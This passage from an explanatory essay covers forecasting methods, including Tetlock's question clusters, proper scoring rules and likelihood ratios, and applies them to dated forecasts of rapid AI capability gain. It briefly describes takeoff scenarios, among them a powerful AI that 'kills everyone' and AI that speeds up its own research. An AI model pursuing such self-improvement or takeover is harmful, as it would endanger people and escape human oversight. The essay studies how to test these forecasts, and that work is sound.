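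The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters showed very little overconfidence, about as little as weather forecasters. However, they were volunteers who enjoyed being right about obscure questions, and a television pundit might react differently. One commenter on *Tetlock on the power of precise predictions to counter political polarization*, a forum post that reproduces much of the Iran article, objected that pollsters already make precise predictions and American politics is as polarised as ever. Another replied to a similar complaint that statistics can exist without the people in the dispute making predictions themselves. That seems right, though only as a description of the proposal, which asks the partisans to stake something.

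Forecasters can avoid looking foolish by answering 50% to every question, but such forecasts are useless. Critics suggested that the foxes in Tetlock's 2005 study had done well only because they were timid. Tetlock checked, and found that the foxes were also better at giving high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't.

The biggest difficulty is getting important people to take part. Tetlock told Cowen that he had invited "lots of big shots" and that they had repeatedly turned him down. He imagines a 65-year-old China expert who advises the president and has to compete with 25-year-olds on equal terms. At best, the expert would confirm the reputation he already has. Tetlock said in 2020 that his own adversarial collaborations had "not been all that successful", partly because suitable opponents are hard to find. So the seventh standard, which probably matters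 most for a dispute between two schools of thought, had much less of a track record than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, lists debates about the future of AI in *About FRI* among the subjects to which it has applied adversarial collaboration.

### How question clusters work

Tournaments can usually score only narrow questions. A government wants to know whether China is becoming more aggressive, but a referee can only settle a question such as whether Chinese and Japanese ships will clash near certain islands by December. Tetlock calls this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Critics of his tournaments compared them to the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there.

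His solution is the question cluster, a set of short-range questions whose answers bear on one large question that nobody can settle yet. For China, the set might also include questions about fishing rights, defence spending and drone sales. Experts first suggest events that are more likely under one view than under its rival. For each event, they then estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the event is under one view as under the other. Forecasters give their probabilities for the events, and everyone can adjust the odds on the large question as the results come in.

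In the EA Global conversation Tetlock showed a cluster on whether there would be widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025. One item was an unmanned combat aircraft defeating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by 2020, and the experts gave it a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose you had put the chance of robotic warfare at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the aircraft won, you would double the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%:

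new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

An AI program did beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none in a simulated contest in August 2020. This met the deadline only if "by 2020" includes the year 2020.

The ratio for a success isn't enough to work out how far the odds should fall after a failure. Another item in the cluster, with a ratio of 2.5, was the robot Atlas completing an army navigation course without a tether. The experts could have reached 2.5 by giving the event a 50% chance if robotic warfare was coming and 20% if it wasn't, or by giving it 5% and 2%. If Atlas fails, the odds of robotic warfare fall by more than a third in the first case (50% ÷ 80% = 0.625) and by about 3% in the second (95% ÷ 98% ≈ 0.97). We therefore need both probabilities for every item to use the cluster properly.

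We also can't simply multiply the ratios when the items overlap. If both robots depended on the same advance in computer vision, counting both successes would largely mean counting the same evidence twice.

Tetlock doesn't claim that the experts' ratios are correct. He thinks experts are better at producing good questions than good answers. In his 2015 class, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that several aggressive acts might each have a local cause and not add up to an aggressive policy. Tetlock agreed, and said that a cluster can only tip a debate one way or the other.

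Tetlock attributes a more direct method for some large questions to Drazen Prelec of MIT. For example, forecasters predict whether a panel of experts will say, at the end of next year, that Russia has become more aggressive. The question then has a definite answer even if no one defines "aggressive", but the quality of that answer depends on the quality of the panel.

### Tetlock's AI cluster

Tetlock also built a question cluster about AI. The large question was whether AI was driving a "fourth industrial revolution", which he described in 2019 as one that would disrupt white-collar labour markets by 2040 or 2050. His slides from June 2016 list five indicators.

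| Indicator | Deadline | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, beats Lee Sedol at Go | 2016 | Yes, by four games to one |
| Driverless Uber cars in Las Vegas | 2017 (2018 in the later talk) | No |
| IBM's Watson beats the best medical diagnostician | 2017 (2018 in the later talk) | No such contest took place |
| Half of accounting jobs automated | 2020 | No |
| Robotics industry exceeds $155 billion | 2020 | Depends on what counts as robotics |

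In 2019, before the last two were due, Tetlock concluded that the future was coming, "but more slowly than some people might have thought in 2015". He said AlphaGo's victory had raised the probability of the large scenario "a little bit".

One success and three failures seem to count against the scenario, but the slides give no likelihood ratios, so we can't say how strongly. Several of the items were also poor indicators. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months before the date on the slides, so the result was already known. In 2019 Tetlock described the item as beating "the world Go champion". A strict referee might not have counted the Lee Sedol match, because the top-ranked player in 2016 was Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo a year later.

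The Las Vegas item depended on one company in one city, so it was a better measure of Uber's progress than of AI's. Uber suspended its road tests in March 2018 after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its rival Lyft was offering rides in self-driving cars in Las Vegas that year, though with a safety driver at the wheel. The accounting item depended partly on politics, since, as Tetlock noted, Congress has some control over how much work there is for accountants. The robotics item had no specified data source, and estimates that include drones and services are many times larger than those that count only factory robots.

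A more serious problem is that the large question was about office work, but none of the five items concerned general-purpose programs that read and write text. That kind of AI spread through offices a few years later, so someone who lowered their estimate in 2020 because of the failures would have been badly prepared. The experts had picked events that were vivid and easy to check, and had mostly guessed wrong about which technology would matter. Better wording wouldn't have fixed that, but it might have helped to ask about general abilities, such as how well any program could draft a report, instead of particular products.

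The cluster also did not test rapid capability gain, because AI could replace half of all accountants over thirty years without a takeoff, and a takeoff could begin inside a laboratory before any accountant lost a job.

### Long ranges and rare disasters

Tetlock acknowledges that his methods work only over limited periods. Most forecasts in the IARPA tournaments covered a year or less, and the longest covered 18 to 24 months. He told 80,000 Hours that good forecasters might keep some advantage at five to ten years, though a shrinking one, and that he didn't expect them to do well a generation or a century out. He compared history to a deck of cards. About seven good shuffles destroy the order of a new deck, and although history shuffles more slowly, chance still builds up until skill makes almost no difference.

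Even within the tournaments, the size of the superforecasters' advantage is uncertain. In 2015 Tetlock said that they could forecast 400 days ahead about as accurately as ordinary forecasters could 80 days ahead. In his slides a year later, he changed the 80 days to 150.

His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, relayed the philosopher Nick Beckstead's objection that Tetlock might be too pessimistic. Beckstead's argument was that superforecasters do well on almost every subject anyone has tried, so they may keep an edge over longer periods too. Wiblin added that it is very hard to say when algorithms will transform society, but that computing power grows along trends forecasters can extend. Tetlock accepted this for "some things", and said that long-range forecasts are more believable when strong science supports them, as with the future of the sun. The theory of rapid capability gain has no comparable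 science behind it, and it predicts a sharp break in the trend.

Tetlock trusts his results least at sharp historical breaks. When Wiblin asked which of his findings was most likely to be wrong, he said he was "not sure there are superforecasters" at a historical discontinuity. Almost nobody in 1910 foresaw a war as deadly as the one that began in 1914.

Rare catastrophes are another problem. The tournaments mostly reward people for judging events with a 5 to 95% chance of happening, and forecasters gain little by distinguishing a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a billion. If the harm is large enough, that difference could matter more than anything else. Tetlock suggests checking whether people's estimates are at least consistent. For example, nobody should think death in a car accident is more likely than death from any cause. He also suggests asking forecasters to flag certain dangers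 even when the probability is low. But in 2019 he said of both clusters and consistency checks, "we don't have a solution to it".

Tetlock said in his 2015 class that protection against extreme events is too expensive for people to prepare for everything, so they have to set priorities, which requires probabilities. He also doesn't want forecasters to exaggerate, even in a good cause. When Cowen suggested in March 2020 that bolder warnings might have prepared the world for Covid-19, Tetlock replied that experts who announced a 30 to 50% chance of a new virus every year would soon have lost their audience.

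*Improving judgments of existential risk*, by Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov, argues that ordinary tournaments can track short-run events that might precede a catastrophe, but that this helps only if those events really are precursors and suggest how to respond to the danger. The paper therefore proposes rewarding people for finding early warning signs and explaining why they matter, as well as for accurate probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has since brought superforecasters and AI experts together in a tournament on existential risk. 80,000 Hours discusses the tournament in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*.

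## Can a probability be proved wrong?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that rapid capability gain will begin by the end of 2030. If it does, the forecaster can say that things with a 30% chance often happen, and if it doesn't, that the more likely outcome occurred. The claim has a number and a date, but it still seems as hard to refute as "there is a possibility".

This is logically correct, since an outcome can contradict only a forecast of 0% or 100%. But science relies on many probabilities that no observation strictly contradicts, and scientists still test them. Popper proposed adopting a rule in advance for when to reject them. The Bayesian alternative is to compare the probabilities that rival theories gave to the outcome and shift belief towards the theory that gave the higher one.

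### Popper's rule

Popper recognised that probabilities were a serious problem for his account of science. The claim "This coin lands heads half the time" does not rule out a thousand heads in a row. It makes such a run extremely unlikely in any one attempt, but almost certain to turn up if people toss the coin for long enough. Therefore, no finite number of tosses can contradict the claim.

If we may appeal to any coincidence, however unlikely, we can explain anything. Popper used gravity as an example. Someone could suppose that particles move at random, and that we happen to live in an extremely rare period when they have all moved as if they attracted one another.

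Popper's solution was a methodological rule that scientists should never attribute a reproducible effect to a series of accidents. The molecules in a small volume of gas could, by chance, all draw together for a moment. A physicist who saw this once could not make it happen again, and might suspect a measurement error. But if it happened whenever anyone repeated the experiment, physicists should treat the probabilities that made it so unlikely as false. Logic doesn't force them to, and they have to decide how unlikely is too unlikely. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, notes that Popper considered this cut-off a matter of convention.

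We can write a similar rule for forecasts. Suppose someone makes twenty independent predictions at 90% each, and everyone agrees beforehand to reject the 90% figure if the chance of so few or fewer coming true was less than 1%. If the figure is right, the chance of thirteen or fewer coming true is about 0.24%, and the chance of fourteen or fewer is 1.1%. They would therefore reject the figure if thirteen or fewer came true, but not if fourteen did.

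This rule can't reject a single forecast of 30%, because no sensible cut-off would exclude an outcome given a 30% or a 70% chance. It could reject a single forecast of 99.9%, so it can test very confident forecasters. We also can't rerun the years to 2030 to check whether the result is reproducible. Popper's early theory treated a probability as a frequency in a long random sequence, which hardly fits an event that may happen only once. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also defended a view of probability as an objective property of an experimental set-up. On that view a single event can have a probability, but we can still observe the outcome only once.

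In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, Sober makes the broader objection that a low probability is not in itself a reason to reject a theory. He imagines a roulette wheel with a 1 in 38 chance of landing on double zero. It spins 3,800 times and lands there 100 times, exactly as often as we should expect. Yet the probability of that exact sequence is about 1 in 10²⁰¹. Popper's rule avoids rejecting the theory here because it depends only on the share of double zeros, not their order. But whoever applies the rule has to choose which feature of the results matters, as well as the cut-off.

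### Comparing two views

Mellers and colleagues explain that Bayesian methods can handle events that have never happened before because they treat a probability as a degree of belief. Bayesians use the likelihood ratio to compare rival forecasts, as Tetlock does in his question clusters, rather than asking whether an outcome refutes a single forecast.

The comparison can reverse the verdict that a cut-off would give. In an example Sober takes from the statistician Richard Royall, a servant brings you one of two urns, and you draw a white ball. White balls make up 2% of one urn and 0.0001% of the other. A rule that rejects any hypothesis giving the result a probability below 5% would reject the idea that you have the 2% urn, even though the white ball favours that urn by 20,000 to one. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder similarly distinguish statistics designed for making decisions, such as whether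 to reject a hypothesis, from those that measure evidence. To measure evidence, they recommend the Bayes factor, which is the same as the likelihood ratio when each view gives a single probability.

In a well-known objection, someone shuffles what looks like an ordinary deck and draws the ace of diamonds. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds made this draw certain, so the draw favors it over the hypothesis of a normal deck by 52 to one. Any other card would have favored a matching trick deck just as strongly. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) discusses Royall's answer that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck, but not strong enough to overcome our prior belief that the deck is normal.

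After any surprise, it is easy to construct a theory that makes it look inevitable. Writing down probabilities beforehand stops a forecaster from doing this, but with enough published forecasts about AI, somebody is bound to look prophetic by luck. Similarly, if 52 people each predict that a deck contains only copies of one card, and each names a different card, the first draw will put one of them 52 to one ahead of the theory that the deck is normal. If the deck is normal, a second draw would prove that person wrong, because they had ruled out every other card.

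### Why honesty is the best policy

A public score helps only if forecasters give their real opinions. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters could find it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather. He wanted a score that they couldn't improve by misstating their beliefs.

To see why his score works, let q be the probability you believe and p the one you announce. You expect the event to happen with probability q, in which case your Brier score is (1 − p)², and not to happen with probability 1 − q, in which case it is p². Your expected score is

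q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right depends only on what you believe. The second is the penalty for announcing a different probability, and it is zero only when p equals q.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that you gave to what actually happened. That is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and again lower is better. Your expected score is

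−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

As p rises, the expected score changes at a rate of (p − q) / [p(1 − p)]. The rate is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the score is again lowest when you announce what you believe.

Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. The table shows the score that someone who believes 70% should expect from announcing different probabilities. The last column uses the distance between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring it.

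| Announced probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected plain distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A forecaster scored by the plain distance between forecast and outcome does best by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected result only by reporting the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out this definition. Such a score rewards honesty when the forecaster wants a good score on average. In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster who is unlikely to win may do better by gambling on an extreme answer.

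The logarithmic score is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between very small probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The textbook chapter *Scoring Rules* points out that this extra sensitivity could be good or bad, depending on what you want to reward. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

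Published Brier scores can be on different scales. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used here. Mellers and colleagues mix the two scales. In their example, a forecaster gave a 40% chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. Assad stayed, so the sum they print, which includes both squared errors, comes to 0.32, but they give the answer as 0.16.

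### One event, two forecasters

Now suppose that A gives 40% and B gives 5% to the same event by the end of 2030, with resolution criteria that both accept. (Yudkowsky and Christiano did something similar when they gave different odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

| | Event happens by the deadline | Event does not happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's Brier score | 0.36 | 0.16 |
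| B's Brier score | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| A's logarithmic score | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| B's logarithmic score | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 ÷ 5 = 8 for A | 95 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.6 for B |

The difference between the two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (3.00 − 0.92 = 2.08 ≈ ln 8). If each forecaster's scores are added up over many questions, the difference between the totals therefore measures the evidence for one forecaster over the other.

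B gains much less from being right than A does, because even A thought the event would probably not happen. A reader who started with equal confidence in both views should end up 89% confident in A's view if the event happens, but only 61% confident in B's if it doesn't. If the reader had started with nine times as much confidence in B's view as in A's, they should still slightly favor B's after the event happened, by nine to eight.

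Whether a ratio of 8 counts as strong evidence depends on whose labels you use. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) proposed a scale, reproduced in Statlect's *Jeffreys scale*, on which ratios from 1 to 3 are "barely worth mentioning", those from 3 to 20 are "positive", and those from 20 to 150 are "strong". Royall, however, called a ratio of 8 strong. The labels are conventions, like Popper's cut-off, but the reader can use the ratio itself without them.

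### What a run of questions adds

Likelihood ratios from independent questions multiply, so a series of weak results can together be convincing. In *Hume's Likelihood Ratios*, Fuggetta describes this as inconclusive evidence adding up to certainty in practice. Suppose A gives each of ten independent events a 40% chance and B gives each a 5% chance.

| Events that happen, out of ten | Combined likelihood ratio |
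| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 to 1 for B |
| 1 | 7.8 to 1 for B |
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 20 to 1 for A |
| 4 | 260 to 1 for A |

A run of forecasts also lets us check calibration. When Brier examined 85 forecasts of rain, he found that it had rained only about half the time when the forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, which no single day could have revealed. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and still tell us little about which days will be wet. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the wet occasions from the dry ones. That forecaster would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

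Scores are directly comparable only if everyone answers the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery point out that weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so a forecaster may score better just because the weather was easier to predict. Someone forecasting AI could similarly earn an excellent average score by repeatedly predicting that the next month's models will not cause a catastrophe.

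Even when forecasters answer the same questions, the choice of score can decide who wins. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is. Suppose A and B answer thousands of questions, A always with 40% and B always with 5%, and the events happen 20% of the time. B then has the better average Brier score, 0.18 against 0.20. But A has the better logarithmic score, 0.59 against 0.64, because that score heavily penalizes B's 5% forecasts whenever the event happens. Contestants therefore need to agree beforehand on the score as well as the questions.

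As with Tetlock's clusters, we can't simply multiply the ratios when questions overlap, and questions about AI often do. Suppose we ask ten questions on whether AI agents will complete ten kinds of long software project by 2030. One improvement in how agents plan their work might settle all ten. If all ten happen and we multiply the ratios, the combined ratio favors A by 8¹⁰, more than a billion to one. But if the ten events could only happen together, we have observed one event and the correct ratio is still 8.

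Most real cases lie between these extremes. The remedy is to ask forecasters for conditional probabilities, meaning how likely the second event is if the first one happens. If A and B both answer 90%, the second success has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence about which of them is right. It would also help to ask about different things, such as chip production, AI researchers' productivity and robot performance. Even these share some causes, including how much investors are willing to spend.

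### What an uneventful wait proves

Many warnings about rapid capability gain put it only a few years away. Suppose one view gives a 50% chance that it begins within four years. If the chance is the same each year, call it h, then the chance of four years without the event is (1 − h)⁴. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives h ≈ 0.16, or about 16% a year. A rival view puts the chance at 2% a year. If ten years then pass without the event:

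- the first view gave this a probability of 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.18;
- the rival gave it 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82;
- the likelihood ratio is about 4.6 for the rival.

So ten years without the event, two and a half times the period in which it has even odds under the first view, are only moderate evidence against that view. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two views should still give the first about an 18% chance of being right. It would take almost twenty years without the event for the evidence to reach Kass and Raftery's "strong" category. If the event happened in the eleventh year, that year alone would favour the first view by about eight to one, which would more than cancel the evidence from the previous ten years.

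The calculation assumes that the chance is constant. If a view implies that nothing can happen until AI reaches some level, quiet years before then are no evidence against it. If it implies that the risk should already be rising steeply, quiet years are stronger evidence against it than they would be with a constant chance. Before the wait begins, the view's supporters have to specify how they expect the chance to change over time.

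Forecasters also have to keep their old forecasts on record. A forecaster might announce every January that there is a 50% chance of rapid AI capability gain within four years. In January 2026 this means by the end of 2029, and in January 2027 it means by the end of 2030. If readers see only the latest announcement, the forecaster never has to admit a failure.

Moving the deadline like this can be honest. Someone who is certain that the chance is 16% a year should give the same four-year forecast every January, just as a physicist gives an unstable atom the same chance of surviving the next hour however old it is. But nobody should be that certain about AI. A forecaster who is evenly split between 16% a year and 2% a year should start with a chance of about 29% that the event happens within four years, and lower it to about 15% after ten years without the event. To keep the forecast at 29%,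 the forecaster would have to point to new evidence that justifies it.

If someone does keep the record, seven of the 50% forecasts will have come due by the end of 2035. If the event hasn't happened by then, each will score 0.25, whereas the rival's equivalent forecast of about 8% will score 0.006. Multiplying the seven ratios would give more than 70 to one against the forecaster, but the forecasts cover overlapping parts of the same ten years, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence, and the correct ratio is still 4.6 to one.

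### Testing a theory and testing a forecaster

A's 40% might come from the theory that AI systems will speed up their own improvement, or from a survey or a hunch. If the event doesn't happen, B has the better score, but we have learned little about the theory unless we know that the 40% followed from it. A forecaster's good record doesn't show that a theory is right either. Someone who has forecast elections and oil prices well may deserve attention when they give rapid capability gain a 20% chance, and still be wrong about what would cause it.

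To test the theory, its supporters must show which probabilities follow from it, and that requires further assumptions. Sober credits the general point to the philosopher Pierre Duhem. We can't predict an eclipse from the laws of optics alone; we also need the positions of the earth, moon and sun. In the same way, we can't derive a probability for 2030 from "AI that can do AI research will rapidly improve itself" without assumptions about when AI will be able to do the research, how much computing power it will have, and how much each improvement helps with the next. If the forecast fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong, rather than the theory.

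Supporters can therefore save the theory by giving up one of the added assumptions, and sometimes they will be right to. Sober requires that the evidence for an assumption not depend on the theory or on the predicted outcome. Suppose there is no takeoff by 2030 and a supporter blames a shortage of chips. The excuse is fair if sales figures show that far fewer chips were available than the forecast assumed. But if the only evidence of a shortage is that there was no takeoff, the same kind of excuse could save any theory from any failure. *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics* (Lutz, 2025) similarly argues that creationism becomes untestable if people protect it from contrary evidence by modifying other theories.

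The probabilities must also differ from a rival theory's. In Sober's example, the claim that an intelligent designer made the vertebrate eye implies that vertebrates have eyes, but so does the claim that the eye arose by chance, so we can't use the existence of eyes to choose between them. Likewise, we can't use the prediction "AI will keep getting better" to choose between a fast takeoff and a slow one, because both imply it.

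Supporters don't have to derive an exact figure. Suppose they all agree that the theory, with assumptions they have stated, implies a probability between 20% and 90%, while B's rival theory implies 5%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio favours their theory by between 4 and 18. If it doesn't, the ratio favours B's by between 1.2 and 9.5. Either way we know which theory gained, though not by exactly how much. But if one supporter derives 60% from the theory and another derives 2%, an outcome that counts against the first will count in favour of the second, so it doesn't test the theory itself.

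## What would a dated forecast of rapid capability gain look like?

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction has a deadline but no definition of AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will score it. Lee contrasts it with the forecasts of LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute consults regularly. The institute asks the panel when AI will outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median answer in spring 2026 was 2050.

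LEAP's question has a definition but, like the milestones in the 2023 survey, it doesn't concern how fast AI will improve afterwards. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may mean by a "timeline", including the time until AI has taken over AI research, until human decisions no longer make a difference, and until everybody is dead. A forecaster must therefore first choose an event, and there are four main candidates.

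| Event | What the fast view predicts | What the slow view predicts | Who could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doublings of world output | no four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | a four-year doubling comes first | statistical agencies, a year or more later |
| Time between two AI milestones | days to about two years | many years | a panel or a test named in advance |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | a jump from 2 times to 10 times within months | a climb over many years, or a plateau | AI companies, or auditors they let in |
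| A break in a measured trend | ten or more years of normal progress in one year | the old trend, perhaps somewhat steeper | anyone, if the test scores are public |

### Doublings of world output

In 2018, Paul Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows just under 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. Christiano expected the four-year doubling to come first because people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology earlier, and a slightly worse version of something transformative is still very valuable.

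A takeoff that failed this test would be unusual but not unprecedented. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times as many, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, without an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years, but the records are sparse.

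AI Impacts also interpreted "before" to mean that the longer doubling must end before the shorter one begins. Without this rule, nearly every fast takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles during 2034 has normally also doubled over the four years from 2031 to 2034.

Yudkowsky accepted the test in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He said he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI converting the solar system over a few days counted as a one-year doubling. He expects world output to stay on its usual trend until the world ends abruptly. He thinks regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from transforming the economy, and only an AI powerful enough to ignore such barriers would break the trend.

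So the two sides predict different things, but the test can give the wrong answer. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years while remaining such a small part of the economy that world output hardly moved. In a reply, Christiano considered a simple case where AI and people produce interchangeable goods. Suppose human output is 1 unit a year and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years the total rose from just over 1 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

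If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.5 to 3. The total rose only from about 1 to 1.5 in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast. The test therefore classifies growth as fast if an industry quadruples every year but not if it triples, though few people would see a great difference between the two. Christiano said he had moved from a 30% chance of a fast takeoff to 40 or 50%, and that almost all of that probability was now on scenarios close to the boundary. He also thought the result might depend on how statisticians value AI research compared with other mental work.

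Prices cause a further problem, because they can hide a huge difference in AI ability from measures of output. Suppose statisticians measure output by how many baskets of typical goods the world could buy, and AI makes half of the basket, by value, ten times cheaper. The basket now costs 55% of what it did, so measured output rises about 1.8 times. If those goods become ten thousand times cheaper instead, output only doubles, because people still have to pay for the other half.

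The growth test can also indicate a slow takeoff when the theory of rapid capability gain is right. Yudkowsky imagined a fairly crude AI that persuades voters to open borders and allow more housing, which doubles world output in four years. A far more powerful AI then arrives and kills everyone. Christiano would have won the bet about growth, even though AI went from crude to overwhelming in one jump.

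### The time between two milestones

The most direct test of the theory is to name two milestones and measure the time between them. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much AI safety research, Tom Davidson asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020.

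Davidson's measure can mislead because it depends only on the endpoints. If AI went from 20% to 99% of tasks in six months and then needed ten years for the last 1%, the takeoff would count as slow, even though nearly all of the gain came in the first six months. Employment statistics can't settle the forecast, because "could readily automate" refers to ability rather than use. To score it, somebody would have to test AI systems on a fair sample of the world's mental work.

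The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as existing when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers with no AI. These definitions are clear, but companies are unlikely to face either choice, so a referee would have to guess what they would do.

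A popular vote can settle a forecast without a definition of AGI. The prediction market Manifold does this for a question on whether six months or fewer will separate AGI from superintelligence. A monthly poll of users decides when each has arrived. Much like Prelec's panels of experts, the poll always produces an answer. But a third of respondents already believed that a weak form of AGI existed when the market opened. If impressed users declare AGI too early, the recorded gap will be long even if AI later goes from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks.

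### How much AI speeds up AI research

We can also try to measure the feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that in Davidson's model, early systems speed up AI research a little, and later ones, which do most of the research, speed it up many times. The final stages therefore go by much faster than the early ones. Both camps can accept that the speed-up will grow, but they dispute how long it would take to go from twofold to tenfold, and whether it would ever get that far.

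A forecast has to specify what is speeding up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) stress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which does not increase just because researchers become more productive.

A forecast also has to specify how much of the change must come from AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a written threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's progress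 was about twice its earlier rate. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. On those estimates, Anthropic's progress meets the company's threshold but would not meet one that required AI alone to double the pace.

People who know the rule may still disagree about whether a company has met it. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, whereas the company told investors that it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily decide who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to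 publish its main conclusions.

AI could make research ten times as productive without causing rapid capability gain, if improvements also became ten times as hard to find. Rapid gain could also happen without AI first making research much more productive. Astral Codex Ten describes a takeoff that follows from a single key insight, and if a person had that insight, AI might have contributed almost nothing to research before the takeoff began.

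### A break in a trend

With a long enough series of test scores, we can look for a break in the trend and measure it by how many years of progress at the old rate happen in a single year. This doesn't require a definition of human-level AI, and anyone can repeat the calculation if the scores are public.

The result depends heavily on which scores go into it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the change in Anthropic's pace of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. A forecaster must therefore choose the series of scores, the years that define the old trend and the companies to include before seeing the data.

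A clear break would still not prove the theory, because a company can also raise its scores by tripling its spending or by training its models for the test. An unbroken trend would not refute it either. A measure that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, and if that is enough to go from human level to far beyond it, the gain has been rapid. We would also have to know what capability a given score represents. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used to base their forecasts on the task time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. In August 2026 they said it was unclear which time horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an automated coder.

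### From "if" to "by when"

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2032, and a 30% chance that, if so, world output doubles within one year by the end of 2035. Multiplying these gives an 18% chance that both happen. But the doubling might also come without automation by 2032, perhaps because automation arrives in 2033. If the forecaster gives it a 5% chance in that case, the total is

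(60% × 30%) + (40% × 5%) = 18% + 2% = 20%

Anyone can score this unconditional forecast once the figures for 2035 are out. The 30% forecast is conditional on AI research being fully automated by the end of 2032, so it can't be scored if that doesn't happen.

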